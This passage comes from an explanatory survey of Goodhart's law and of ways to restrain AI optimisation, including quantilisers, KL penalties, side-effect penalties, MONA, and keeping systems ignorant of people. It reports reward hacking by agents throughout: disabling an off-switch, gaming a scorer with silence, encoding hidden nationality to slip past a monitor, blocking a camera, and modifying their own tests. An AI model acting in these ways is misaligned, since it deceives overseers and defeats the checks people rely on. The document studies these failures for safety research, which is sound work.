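| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

The table gives the best result for each type of penalty. The researchers could identify these results because they could measure the true objective, which a real designer usually can't.

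They also tested a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. True reward was 16.37 for the base policy and fell to 9.16 when they optimised the proxy without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared one. The penalties prevented a large loss, but the gain over the base policy was small. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the two can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

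### Stopping early

Designers can also stop training before the proxy reaches its maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward function as a list of how much each action is worth in each situation. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the expected reward. Reward functions can therefore be treated as directions in a space of possible policies, with an angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule assumes designers know that this angle is at most θ, even though they don't know the true reward.

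Training moves the policy through this space in steps. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, then in the worst case it makes an angle φ + θ with the true reward. The step cannot reduce the true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that

cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is how fast the proxy rises per unit of movement, as a share of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half the fastest possible rate. Early in training, the policy can usually move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Later, the limits of what is possible in its environment force it to turn away from that direction, so φ and the danger both increase.

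Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, mostly grids and random networks of states. Without the rule, optimising the proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If designers underestimate θ, the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule.

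Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find in advance the point at which further optimisation of a general-purpose AI becomes harmful, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument supports having a limit but also makes it harder to decide where to set it. The stopping rule works for someone who can bound the proxy's error, but the electricity company's error comes from things it forgot to measure, so its θ would be largely a guess.

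### When the base policy is an imitation

Quantilisers and penalties both inherit the faults of their base. In practice the base is often a model trained to predict people, and such a model may give some probability to actions people would never take. Suppose the engineers would never disable the sensors, but the model gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The harmful plan in the first grid example would then be in the base only because of the model's error, but the quantiliser would still choose it 1 time in 100.

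This problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove for an idealised imitator. It considers every hypothesis about the engineers that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Their proof works roughly like this:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the engineers' records.
2. Write a second one that makes the same predictions until something happens for the first time, such as a day when wind supplies the whole grid. After that, it predicts that the engineers will do whatever gets a nearly maximal score.
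3. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, because the event has never happened.
4. If the event and the scoring rule are simple, the second program is only slightly longer. Each extra bit halves its weight, but the weight never reaches zero.

An agent with a KL limit can wait for such an event and then start maximising. If the second program is 100 bits longer, the switch adds at most about 69 nats to the KL divergence, however long the agent goes on maximising. Over a million actions, this is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a per-action limit that looks strict can still permit it. More records help little, because they only rule out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring.

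Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the base policy. The agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent used much of the allowance early to establish a pattern in which the teacher and the student both said nothing. The scorer gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Once the pattern was established, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the remaining allowance.

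The agent with 10 nats did the same, but less consistently. A departure of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. In 89 percent of transcript comparisons, another language model preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance.

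The experiment shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that no person would show. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that high-scoring strategies are simple because they score highly, since the agent's strategy in the experiment, saying nothing, is simple whatever its score. The idealised imitator is also very different from a real language model.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It takes the most credible hypotheses about how the engineers would act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. If the correct hypothesis is among them, an action the engineers would never take gets a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for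 help. It asks less often over time, but the method takes too much computation to run exactly, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test.

### Extreme errors

Even with a perfect imitation of the engineers as the baseline, a gap can remain between proxy score and true value if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' plans triggers a software fault that records a score of one million. An agent that chooses this plan once in 1,000 times, and otherwise acts like the engineers, raises its average score by about 1,000, although its other 999 plans are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the engineers' behaviour is only about 0.006 nats, so almost any KL penalty would allow it.

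Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, there are always policies that reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the base policy, but no more true value. In their model, optimising the score this way is wasted effort, and it is disastrous only if the behaviour that raises the score does damage itself. If the errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty on divergence makes the true value rise without limit.

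They find the same split for a system that picks at random from all actions scoring above a threshold, as some satisficers and all quantilisers do. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold far enough brings the average true value back to its starting level, because nearly all the actions that pass do so only because errors inflate their scores.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. If a policy had produced the highest-scoring text 1 percent of the time, its KL divergence would have been over 13 nats and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about extreme errors, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, so a light tail may not be enough. They conclude that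 the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human ratings works as well as it does.

Designers can cap extreme scores. This works if they are all errors, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss.

Another method for language models is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular bad answer is among them is at most N times its base probability, so the method has the quantiliser's guarantee with N in place of 1/q. Reward hacking is still possible if the scores are accurate only for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting from each score a penalty that grows with how unusual the answer is. This helps only with bad answers that are measured as unusual, and it also lowers the scores of good answers that are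 original.

### Repeated choices and the cost of restraint

MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The 1/q guarantee covers a single choice, and a system that acts at scale makes many. Suppose a blackout requires one step on each of three successive days, and the engineers take each step independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability that they take all three is then 1 in a billion. If each step scores well, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 may take each with a probability of 1 in 100, which makes the blackout 1,000 times as likely. Over n choices, the multiplier can reach (1/q)^n.

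The company could have the agent choose a plan for the whole year at once, so that the tenfold cap covers everything it does. But an agent that chooses from the top tenth of year-long plans is only about as selective as an engineer who draws up ten such plans and keeps the best. This would make the agent safer, but not much more useful than the engineer.

The guarantee also ignores benefits that the agent stops providing. Perhaps one ordinary plan in 100 includes an inspection that never affects the outage count but would reveal a cracked dam. That plan scores only 20, so a quantiliser with q at 0.1 never chooses it. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be enormously good or bad, only exact imitation offers any guarantee. If hidden losses are small, designers might as well maximise the proxy. Quantilising suits tasks in between, where doing somewhat better than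 a person is enough and the main worry is a rare disaster.

Such limits also keep a system away from good ideas that people would almost never have. If the engineers have a one in a billion chance of producing the best design for the grid, the agent will hardly ever choose it unless q is close to a billionth, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the base harm. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". A company that accepts this limitation may have to compete with one that doesn't. In the grid example, the rival's maximiser scores 100 and the quantiliser averages about 70, so anyone who sees only the outage records will prefer the rival until there is a blackout.

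## Limiting side effects, time horizon and knowledge of people

A quantiliser's restraint comes from the human behaviour that makes up its base distribution. Designers can also restrain a system by penalising it for changing its surroundings, training it to look only one step ahead, or keeping it ignorant of people. None of these methods requires the system to model what its designers meant, although they may still depend on somebody's understanding of it in another way.

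### Penalising side effects

A robot whose target is to cross a room as fast as possible will break a vase that stands in its way. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then have to think of everything else in the room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues looked for a penalty that covers damage in general. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty.

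An obvious choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But this treats all irreversible changes alike, so an agent that had broken one vase would lose nothing by breaking a hundred more. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 if x is unreachable to 1 if the agent is already there. In a room with 100 possible arrangements, pushing a crate along a wall might put 10 of them out of reach, and wedging it in a corner 80. If R is 1 for reachable arrangements and 0 for the rest, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.8, so the agent has a reason to keep the crate out of the corner.

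Alexander Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), considers goals instead of states. It first appeared in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals besides its real task, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the penalty for taking action a in state s as

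Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal i if it first took action a. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is its ordinary reward, λ is the weight on the penalty, and Scale(s) is the total it could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

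For example, a factory robot might get a reward of 1 for driving straight through an expensive machine and 0.9 for driving round it. After doing nothing, it could score 50 on one auxiliary goal and 30 on another, and the sum of these, 80, is the scale. Going round the machine would change the scores to 49 and 30, and wrecking it would change them to 10 and 28. The total changes are 1 and 42, so the penalties are about 0.01 and 0.53 after dividing by 80. With λ at 0.67, Turner's usual setting in small tests, going round is worth about 0.89 and going through about 0.65.

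Turner found that the auxiliary goals could be random. In his grid worlds, each goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. In one world, the shortest route pushed a crate into a corner permanently, and five random goals were enough to make the agent take a different route. In another, the agent earned a point for reaching a certain square, but a switch would turn the agent off after two steps unless it disabled the switch first. An ordinary learning agent disabled the switch, while an AUP agent that planned ahead left it alone and gave up the point. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would have greatly changed what the agent could achieve. A relative reachability agent also disabled the switch, because its penalty covered only losses and staying on is a gain.

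AUP also worked, though less consistently, in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. Turner's agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On one task the agent caused 39 percent as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned slightly more reward, but on another it caused only about a quarter fewer side effects.

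These penalties protect against damage that is hard to undo, which is one consequence of pursuing a target literally, but they do little to prevent the literal pursuit itself. A boat that circled in a lagoon without hitting anything would incur almost no penalty, because the targets reappear and the boat can leave at any time. Loosening a safety threshold is also easy to reverse, so the grid agent would incur little penalty for it unless the penalty accounted for the blackout that might follow months later. Accounting for the blackout means forecasting what would happen if the agent loosened the threshold and then did nothing more, and comparing that with what would happen if it had left the threshold alone.

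Turner describes the process as a repeated game in which designers give the agent a flawed target, see what it does and correct the target. If a robot goes to the wrong place, designers can give it a better target the next day, but a new target will not repair a machine the robot has wrecked. The penalty is meant to keep the world in a condition where corrections still help.

### What the penalty takes for granted

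Somebody has to choose the baseline, the auxiliary goals and the weight. The importance of the baseline is the easiest to see, because a bad one gives the agent new incentives to misbehave. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts. One carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The other carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end unless the agent lifts it off, which earns the agent its reward.

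| Baseline | What the agent has a reason to do |
| --- | --- |
| The world as it was at the start | Take the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't uneat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken without the agent |
| The world if the agent did nothing at this step | Leave the sushi alone, rescue the vase and then stop |

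The last baseline looks right only to somebody who knows that customers should get their food and that rescued vases should stay rescued. Turner similarly argues that each baseline carries an assumption about how the world is already arranged to suit the true objective. His decision to penalise gains as well as losses also reflects people's wish to be able to switch the agent off.

The weight β has to separate intended effects from side effects. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the agent should break the eggs because the omelette is valuable and there is no other way to make it, whereas walking round the vase takes a few seconds. The penalty works only if β is high enough to protect the vase and low enough to allow the omelette. In Turner's grid worlds, an AUP agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.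 Turner suggests starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which requires somebody who can recognise useful behaviour.

There is a good case on the other side, because the designers make these choices once and the choices are very general. The same baseline handles the sushi and the vase, although nobody tells the agent what either is for. The random auxiliary goals contain no information about what anyone wants, but they work because goals tend to depend on the same things. A wrecked machine or a blocked corridor gets in the way of many aims, probably including the designers' real one. An engineer could set up an AUP agent for the electricity company without knowing why the company counts outages.

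The engineer therefore builds in a broad assumption about people, that they usually want to keep their options open and be able to correct their machines. This is some knowledge of human values, but not of what the company meant by its target. The penalty would count equally against demolishing an old power station whether the company wanted it demolished or kept. To get it demolished, the company would have to raise the reward for demolition or lower the penalty's weight.

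But even random goals depend on how the agent describes the world. If the grid agent's data include line voltages but nothing about hospitals, no goal defined on those data will reflect that a hospital has lost power. Turner acknowledges that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't capture.

Turner's thesis also makes the dependence on human wishes explicit by treating the problem as a kind of assistance game. The agent starts with a range of objectives that the person might have, and at each step there is a probability p that the person reveals the true one. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

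(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V(s)]

The averages are over the possible objectives. For each objective, R(s) is the immediate reward and V(s) is the most the agent could achieve from state s if that objective turned out to be correct. The second term rewards the agent for staying able to serve whichever objective the person reveals. In this version, the agent needs only a vague prior about what people want, because someone who knows will tell it later. Turner warns that an agent trying to stay able to achieve many things might also try to prevent people from correcting it.

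*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP in a way that relies more directly on human judgement. Its method lets designers replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring functions they like, and adjusts λ while the system runs. It guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, so the value of the guarantee depends on that person's understanding.

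### Looking one step ahead

A side-effect penalty leaves the agent free to make long plans. Many of the worst ways to pursue a literal proxy target need such plans, because an early step makes a later one possible. The grid agent might first persuade the engineers to send all the sensor logs through its own software by arguing that this would speed up repairs. Weeks later, it could start deleting outage records. Neither step would lower the outage count much without the other.

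Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to do this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the total reward it can expect from the next state onwards. Once the agent has learned to delete records, V is higher in states where it controls the logs, so training strengthens the habit of asking for them.

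Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that term. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the agent in it maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can understand why they are useful. If the engineers judge that sending the logs through the agent's software would help with repairs, they approve the request. It gets no extra approval for making deletion possible, even if no engineer has thought of that danger.

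Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a language model that assessed invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the applicant. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and a second model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. But the researchers had set up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Income and expenses predicted that decision only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

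With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored more than 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but the model's performance fell sharply when the researchers switched only the nationalities, which showed that it was using them. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the Welsh woman described her finances as healthy, while the one for the English woman noted how little money she had left. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities made no difference. The two versions had the same monitor and rewards, and differed only in that the summary in MONA earned no credit for the decision that followed.

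The overseer in this experiment understood very little, since it only checked for mentions of nationality and had no criteria for a good loan. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. So the short horizon was mainly what kept MONA from passing on the nationality, and the overseer contributed little.

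An overseer who understands the task matters more for getting useful work done. In a second test, on a small grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this trick 91.5 percent of the time. MONA never did, and it produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. But its approval came from a perfect overseer, which the researchers had built by working out the best way to push in exactly one box, so the overseer already contained a full account of what they wanted.

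Heath replaced it with an overseer trained on examples. The agent still never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

The agent in MONA therefore doesn't need to understand intent, but the overseer does, and being good at prediction is not enough. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will turn out. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why. The overseer would then reward the trick that MONA is supposed to prevent. Something similar happened when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make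 the loan decision and rewarded summaries that led to a high score. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. An agent that can loosen the thresholds with one command, and gets an immediate reward when the count falls, will learn to loosen them unless the overseer disapproves strongly enough. The agent has an incentive to make each action look better to the overseer than it is. Designers have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

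The drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Human experts at the time would have given little approval to AlphaGo's Move 37, for example. If approval comes from accurate estimates of how well an expert would do from each position, the agent will do at least as well as that expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning will usually score higher still, whether or not the higher score reflects better performance on the intended task. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. In early 2025 they did not recommend it for existing systems, whose tricks people could probably still detect and patch.

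### Keeping a system ignorant of people

Neither of the earlier restraints determines how much the system knows about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that designers should sometimes try to keep that knowledge out of the system. On this view, a model of what people want is a hazard as well as a possible safeguard.

Their main example is an advanced AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Its makers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it on invented cities and inspect the results. The designs look sensible, and the AI supplies figures and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant say that how far the makers should trust the designs depends on whether the AI has a model of people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good is probably good, since the AI has information about transport but none about what impresses inspectors. If it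 does, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to the inspectors' judgement.

Suppose one in ten of an AI's designs is good, and every good design passes inspection. If 2 percent of the bad designs also pass, a design that passes has about an 85 percent chance of being good. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, and half of its bad designs pass, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The inspectors are just as careful in the second case, but their inspection is no longer independent of the designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

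Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem completely. If the makers reject bad designs and adjust the AI each time, they will gradually select for an AI whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker, because it acts only when people inspect and change the system, not throughout the AI's own search for a design.

They also expect a system that knows little about people to be less able to manipulate them. A system needs to predict what people will notice and believe in order to hide its activities or talk its way past a security check. Programming errors would be less dangerous too. If a mistake reversed the sign of its objective, a system built to solve puzzles would get worse at puzzles, whereas one built to satisfy human preferences might work to frustrate them.

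None of this stops a system from pursuing a proxy literally. An AI that knows nothing about people can't work out that they would object to a transport plan that minimises travel times by demolishing half the city's homes. Its makers would have to use their own understanding of what they want to rule this out in the specification, along with everything else they would object to. The advantage of keeping the AI ignorant of people is that a bad plan is more likely to look bad.

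Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties with building systems that don't model people. It isn't clear how to use such a system well, because most of what people want is hard to specify without referring to people. A machine that could prove any theorem would not by itself make the future better. For some jobs, modelling people may be the best way to perform well. Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transport system is for passengers, so its specification must include something about where they live and how long they will wait. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant add that side-effect penalties make most sense for agents that operate directly in the world, and that such agents are likely to need a model of people anyway. The two restraints may therefore be hard to combine.

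Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who later worked on MONA, has discussed the proposal with Garrabrant and remains doubtful. Shah agrees that it makes sense to steer AI towards physics and engineering, which require less knowledge of people than sales and marketing do. But he thinks a system that can't model people will be unable to do many valuable tasks. He also expects it to be much harder to build a machine that learns general reasoning from scratch than one that learns it from people.

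The other objection is that keeping a system ignorant of people means giving up much of the supervision of its reasoning. Judging how a system reached its results, as well as the results themselves, could make it much safer, but the system will learn about its overseers from their judgements. In MONA, for example, an agent learns from an overseer's approval at every step, so it steadily receives information about what the overseer likes.

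Garrabrant accepts that a system that works out how to reason without human guidance may do so in ways nobody understands, which is a danger of its own. His main reason for the proposal has changed since 2019. He now stresses that it should be easier to check whether a system is thinking about people at all than whether its thoughts about them are honest or manipulative. A ban on all such thinking might therefore be enforceable even if a ban on only manipulative thinking is not. He and Shah disagree mostly about how well people will be able to oversee systems that do model them; Shah is fairly optimistic and Garrabrant is not. Neither thinks a system kept ignorant of people is likely to work out, but Garrabrant wants researchers to investigate the idea because he is unhappy with all the alternatives.

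In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant observed that an AI trained in an artificial virtual world would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Since then, the leading developers have trained their general-purpose systems on human text. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, take such systems as their starting point. Their plan for Google DeepMind relies on better oversight, with AI helping people to judge what other AI systems do, and on monitoring and restricting systems in case oversight fails. They favour measures that developers can easily add to current training methods, which rules out starting training again without human data.

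Developers might instead try to remove the knowledge after training. Shah and colleagues discuss doing this for dangerous skills and report that no one has found a reliable technique. Knowledge of people would presumably be harder to remove than knowledge of a particular weapon, because nearly all the text a language model is trained on contains it.

Developers can still build specialised systems that know little about people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needs no model of its users, though Shah and colleagues describe its grasp of proteins as far beyond any human's. Developers can also recover some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted by changing how they check the output instead of changing the system. A language model may know exactly what persuades mathematicians, but that won't help it get a false proof past a program that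 checks every step. Transport plans have no such checker, so people have to judge a language model's plan themselves, knowing that the model has read a great deal about what people find convincing.

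## How the answer changes as capability grows

Some restraints hold up better than others as a system improves. An overseer can approve single steps only while the steps are simple enough to judge, and a quantiliser's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. Most results on what happens to a proxy under stronger search concern systems with no model of intent. But many of them also apply to systems that try to do what people mean, because an intent model that contains errors becomes a proxy once a system optimises it.

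### The order in which proxies fail

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart's law into four forms: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that these forms tend to appear in that order as optimisation gets stronger.

Regressional Goodhart occurs even when the only problem is that the proxy is a noisy measure of the true value. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays worse than you would expect from its height. This is the easiest form to correct, because someone who knows how the noise behaves can allow for it. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the proxy is the true value plus or minus 10 with equal probability. If one option has a proxy value of 11 and another has −8, their true values are almost certainly 1 and 2, so the second option is better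 despite its much lower proxy value.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal move together, as the boat's did. There may be no warning of this under weak optimisation.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. A search through a large enough space of plans or programs may turn up some that are themselves adversarial, so the adversary need not come from outside. Tests are poor at revealing this form, because a capable adversary does better by waiting until testing is over to manipulate the proxy.

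Demski and Garrabrant offer the order only as a rough tendency. The boat is one exception, since it ran into an extremal failure with very little ability. But the order does mean that a designer who has dealt with noise in the score has learned little about how the score will behave under a stronger search.

### Sudden and gradual failures

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built flawed proxies by hand for a range of simulated tasks and trained agents on them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that this led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. The true reward sometimes rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. The paper also mentions a simulated running robot that, when optimised better, started cartwheeling so effectively that it broke the simulator. Designers extrapolating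 from weaker agents would not have expected either change.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined a more gradual failure in language models. It used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement and optimised against a less accurate proxy for it. The gold score rose at first and then fell. One possible cause is that the proxy learned to reward length, since longer answers often contain more information and are better as a result. Optimising against that proxy would then select longer answers that are no better.

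Gao and colleagues fitted curves to these results but advised caution in extrapolating them. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers thought the pattern might break down for models that could. Marklund and colleagues mention that agents have since modified the tests that measure their performance, so the curves are now a better guide to weak systems than to strong ones.

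Later theoretical work explains why some proxies fail this way and others don't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. They keep only the options that score highest on the measure, and ask how well the measure still tracks the goal among them as the selection gets stricter. The answer depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy:

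- If they are sufficiently more common in the goal, high scores mostly reflect real quality and optimisation stays useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.
- In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero and further optimisation is wasted.
- In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm, in some cases without limit.

Maier and colleagues point out that these results cover only particular families of distributions. They still think the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. Designers can't easily check this, since anyone who could measure the discrepancy's extreme values would already have a good measure of the goal.

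### When no amount of optimisation could mislead

An ideal proxy would never favour a change that made things worse. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a proxy exists. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

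J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A pair is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one reward function is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically. The main results are about whether any other unhackable pairs exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates them, with a small correction to the one about finite sets:

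- In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.
- In any environment, take any reward function and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line. There is then a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it.

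A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits usually counting for less. An open set contains some policy and every policy close enough to it. The correction adds the condition that the visit counts do not lie on one line, which the original proof used without stating.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but rewards it only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot must clean each room fully or not at all, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on it than another cleans at least as many rooms in total. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

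Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic 50 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but it is worth only 0.6 to the owner, while the second is worth 1.5.

The general proof and the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues both rely on the fact that reward functions act like directions in the space of visit counts. Unless two reward functions point the same way, some small change of policy increases one reward and reduces the other. Such a change is always available within an open set of policies, though it may not be within a finite set.

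This standard is very demanding because it counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if no training process would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict the path that training will take. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are best treated as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise. That applies to a learned model of intent too, unless it ranks policies exactly as its designers would.

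A correct reward function is also not enough if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, except in trivial cases, such a model will also reverse the order of some policies when the set of policies is large. This time, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a nontrivial exception. Greater capability should help here, since a better world model has fewer errors, but it doesn't correct a flawed reward function.

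### Proxies that leave something out

Proxies are often wrong because they leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who values L attributes of the world. Her utility U increases with every attribute, and so does a cost C. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A robot gets a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

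In their example, a company recommends content to its users and values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. The company includes only revenue and engagement in its proxy. The table uses illustrative starting values and assumes no attribute can fall below zero.

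| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest value. If one of them were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

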